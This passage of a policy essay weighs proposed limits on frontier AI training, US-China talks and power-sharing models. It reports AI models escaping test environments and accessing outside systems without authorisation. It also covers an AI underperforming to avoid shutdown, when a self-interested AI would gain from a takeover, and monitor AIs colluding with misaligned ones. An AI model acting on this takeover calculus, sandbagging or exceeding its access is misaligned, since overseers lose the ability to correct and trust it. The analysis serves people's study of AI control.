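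Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better training methods.

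Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They would still welcome such a limit as one part of a larger system, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

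By early December the companies had exchanged data and arguments but had not agreed on a limit. Even an agreed limit would be only partly impartial. It would restrain every company equally and might protect the public from dangerous models, but it would not stop a company from using a permitted model against its critics.

### Whether leaders propose limits to stay ahead

A company that calls for limits may want to stop its rivals from overtaking it. Whether a limit would do that depends on its form. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a fixed ceiling lies three months above its current level. The leader would reach the ceiling in three months and its rival in nine, so a ceiling that lasted longer than nine months would erase the lead. A speed limit that halved everyone's pace would preserve the gap in capability and double the rival's lag from six months to twelve. A self-interested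 leader should therefore prefer speed limits to ceilings. It might also favour expensive safety requirements that smaller competitors could not afford.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, which counts against the suspicion, but the choice of measurement could still favour someone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well and have a total loss of 100, one that divides it into 100 pieces has a loss of 1 per piece, and one that divides it into 150 has a loss of 0.67. Comparing loss per piece would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the limit. However, Pachocki said that the limits should use other measurements too, and the companies could correct the error by measuring loss per word.

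OpenAI has also made some sacrifices. In September, when an AI agent broke out of a test environment, the company paused work on its strongest models. Altman and Brockman said the pause had "a real competitive cost". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The pause and the publication of the scores are better evidence of sincerity than a call for limits that nobody has yet defined.

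Published scores also let companies check that everyone respects a limit, but a company that sees it is clearly ahead may lose interest in fair terms. The companies would do better to agree on the terms before publishing detailed comparisons.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither would restrict the leading country, but both could be useful whoever is ahead, because an accident or a misunderstood cyberattack could hurt either country.

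Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Until such an agreement is in writing, each government can deny it or interpret it as it likes.

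### Three proposals for larger agreements

William MacAskill's proposal would require the least of the leading country. The United States would promise in advance to pause advanced AI development for one month at the start of an *intelligence explosion*, a period when AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when it had begun. During the pause, a convention would draft treaties on issues such as new weapons, resources in space, the treatment of digital beings and how to protect democracy once armies no longer need people. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models.

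MacAskill argues that leaders have reason to support a pause because they are on top now and an intelligence explosion could undermine them in ways they cannot predict. A pause would also make a pre-emptive attack by another country less likely. But the United States would probably still have the final say, and it might soon be strong enough to ignore any treaties. The plan also requires that the United States lead by more than a month and that the explosion be slow enough for delegates to meet.

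Recognising when to call the convention could be the hardest part. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed it. METR reached that view in November, with access to private data. A panel without such access might call the convention months too late.

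Kokotajlo's team asks for much more in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies would publish how they train their most advanced models, though customers' conversations would remain private. Other companies and countries could then catch up with the leader. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other governments would verify the results. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect.

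If the deal collapsed, both sides would have far more computing power than when they signed it and could race faster. The plan therefore lets each country disable or destroy the other's new data centres. Some of these would be in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The United States would give up little by doing this if Chinese progress really does depend on American progress.

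The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop the race, potentially for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴, would be over the limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra computing power, the treaty would also restrict research.

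Scher and colleagues accept that under their treaty the United States would lose its technological lead. A government that expected to win the race safely would refuse to sign, so their case depends on persuading it that the race could end in catastrophe for the winner too. The treaty would restrict companies everywhere, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that governs it. Other countries would have to accept limits that those two could change, and could face sanctions if they refused.

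## Whether the fear of losing control of AI favours shared power

When one controller falls behind another, the second gains what the first loses, so the two can insure each other by agreeing to share. If AI systems stopped obeying anyone, both would lose at once and neither could compensate the other, like neighbours on the same flood plain trying to insure one another against a flood.

In the resource-sharing model, two contenders with even odds each expect a value of 2 from the race and 3.7 from an equal split. Suppose there is a 20% chance, with or without a deal, that AI escapes control and leaves each side with 1 unit, which has a value of 0. The race is then worth 1.6 and the split about 3.0. The risk reduces the value of both options by a fifth, so it cannot change which is better. A favourite with a 95% chance of winning would refuse an even split with or without this risk.

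Controllers can therefore be terrified of losing control of AI and still have no more reason to share power than before. They do have more reason to share if racing makes AI more dangerous, for example because hurried companies skip tests. If the risk of losing control is 40% in a race and 10% under a deal to share power, then for a contender with even odds of winning, racing is worth about 1.2 and sharing about 3.3. Even a contender who was certain to win would prefer half of everything under the deal, because sole victory would be worth only 2.4.

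The table shows the highest chance of winning at which a contender would still accept an even split:

| Risk of losing control without a deal | Risk under an even split | Value rises with the logarithm | Value rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | Accepts at any odds | 79% |
| 40% | 10% | Accepts at any odds | Accepts at any odds |
| 10% | 20% | 82% | 63% |
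| 10% | 40% | 62% | 47% |

In the last two rows, sharing power makes AI more dangerous, perhaps because several nervous partners supervise it badly. Fear of losing control of AI then becomes a reason to gamble on sole power. Whether this fear favours sharing depends on how much safer or more dangerous sharing makes AI, and controllers have little direct evidence about that.

### What controllers can know about the danger

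In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability as another reason for caution.

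OpenAI paused work on its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company later cut off internet access during frontier training altogether, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further changes. The company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

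Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents. Anthropic came across the fourth while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

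Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. In all these tests the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are better evidence of what the models will do when unrestrained than of how released models behave.

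In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's argument relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that many of the later steps treat a lack of evidence of severe misalignment as evidence that there is none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might be better at concealment than the company believes.

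Finding no signs of misalignment is more reassuring when the search was likely to detect them. Suppose a controller initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If monitoring would catch such a model 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If monitoring would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 15%.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They relied entirely on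 Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. In November, METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the report's section on automated research, and it again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, the reassurance will weaken as they improve. Controllers can be fairly confident about this summer's models but much less so about those they will have in two years, when the rules they choose now may matter most.

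### Joint restraint or one careful group

People draw opposite conclusions from this danger. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the other companies.

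*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges is right that METR's position differs from a banking supervisor's, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But evaluators without authority can still be useful. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing records for METR. Rivals will also accept some common inspection. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

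Amodei also thinks that a careful company should be among the leaders. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a company raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. He says this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Calvin had complained about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) points to the tension between Amodei's calls for a slowdown and the increasing speed of his company's AI development.

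The same reasoning can lead someone to seek sole control of AI, which goes far beyond being at the frontier. Suppose a controller wants only to avoid catastrophe, and thinks the risk would be 10% if they ran AI alone, 40% if their rival did and 20% if they shared control. By those estimates, they should try to take over if their chance of winning is above two-thirds. The rival may believe the same with the names reversed. Two well-meaning people will then race each other, which probably makes both their estimates of the risk too low.

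A better argument for centralizing is that fewer projects mean fewer chances of an accident. If five separate projects each have a 10% chance of losing control, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. But this doesn't justify putting one person in charge of a single project, because the six controllers could merge their work and still need each other's consent for dangerous orders.

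Shared authority might be too slow in an emergency, but the controllers can make it easier to stop a system than to start one. Suppose each of the six independently has an even chance of noticing that a system is misbehaving. If any one of them can halt it, there is a 98% chance that at least one will notice and be able to act. If four must agree, the chance that enough of them notice is only 34%. Letting any one controller halt the system also causes more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly halting a safe system in a given month, the work will stop unnecessarily in about one month in four. A controller could also halt the system to extract concessions, so a halt should probably expire after a week or two unless others renew it.

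Outsiders would gain something from such checks, because logs that show an AI system acting against its controllers could also show controllers using it against the public. But controllers who fear only the AI can let inspectors see what it does without orders while hiding the orders they give it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Controllers could also give up control on purpose. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

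Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

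The distinction is sound but may be hard to maintain, because a government could delegate one task after another until officials no longer understood enough to overrule the AI. Keeping people in charge also does not require sharing power, since those people could be a group of six who control everything. Outsiders might reasonably prefer an AI that treats everyone well to a human dictator.

If AI came to govern, the people who control it today would be among the governed. Those who expect this have a selfish reason to want AI that treats powerless people decently. Their position is closer to a real-life veil of ignorance than that of controllers who only risk falling behind a rival. But they could instead train the AI to favour themselves. Nobody has shown that concern for all people is easier to train reliably than loyalty to a small group, so it is unclear which they should choose.

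### Bargaining with AI that no longer needs people

Some people hope that AI will treat humans well because it needs them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this idea with a model in which people and AI divide all resources. Mohseni models AI as if it had preferences, without making any claim about its inner life.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people, but would lose 30% of its output without their work, could give them up to 30% of the resources and still gain from cooperating. If it would lose only 10%, it would not give them the fifth they need. If people could also destroy another 15% of its output, it would again have reason to give them that fifth. But as AI becomes more productive, the same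 damage becomes a smaller share of its output.

Once AI needs nobody and has nothing to fear, people depend on how much it cares about them. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, with 1 − α for its own goal. People can be as well off as before only if

α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

where κ is the AI's output from each unit of resources, x the share that people need and b their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x at a fifth, α must be at least 76% when κ is 10 and 97% when κ is 100. The exact percentages depend on the units, and the trend assumes that AI always has a use for more resources. An AI whose goals were easy to satisfy could leave people alone at little cost.

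In Mohseni's model, rival controllers also have a reason to cooperate. If several groups can supply the same chips or electricity, an AI can play them off against each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A coalition that controls the whole supply can hold out for better terms. But it would keep the gains for itself, and everyone else would depend on its goodwill. Mohseni adds that if AI remains an obedient tool, the question becomes how much the people who control it care about those with less power.

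In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when a self-interested AI would try to remove human control. In his example, people have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down in each period, and it values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods' reward to the AI and a successful takeover is worth 99, so it gains from a takeover if carrying it out loses it less than about 49 periods' reward. Saklakov assumes that takeovers always succeed. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need about a 51% chance of success to gain from trying, even if the attempt itself used up no reward. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible when an AI would lose nothing by a takeover, because people who understand this should shut it down first.

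People may not know when to do so. In Mohseni's model, if people halt any AI that proves highly capable, such an AI gains by appearing weaker, even if it means no harm. This is a reason not to rely only on capability limits like those OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing. Mohseni also recommends that, while people can still stop AI development, they build devices that bind AI to future terms, since a stronger AI would get better terms for itself.

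Unreliable AI would also weaken agreements between people that depend on an AI enforcer. Suppose an AI enforces an even split between two rivals but might escape control and ruin both. If value rises with the logarithm of resources and racing carries no such danger, rivals with even odds should accept the enforcer if the risk of ruin is below 46%. A favourite with an 80% chance of winning should accept a risk of no more than about 14%, and one with a 90% chance no more than about 3%.

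Using AI to watch the enforcer helps only while most of the watchers are trustworthy. Suppose that well-behaved AI systems leave a fifth of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Trustworthy monitors catch 80% of the misaligned systems and take away half their resources. In Mohseni's model, the misaligned systems die out if they start as less than half of the population that supplies the monitors, and take over if they start as more than half. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside that population. Anthropic, by contrast, used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by its wider search for Claude's misbehaviour.

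Agreements that people enforce could become stronger for the same reason, because a winner who can't trust automated soldiers still depends on human ones.
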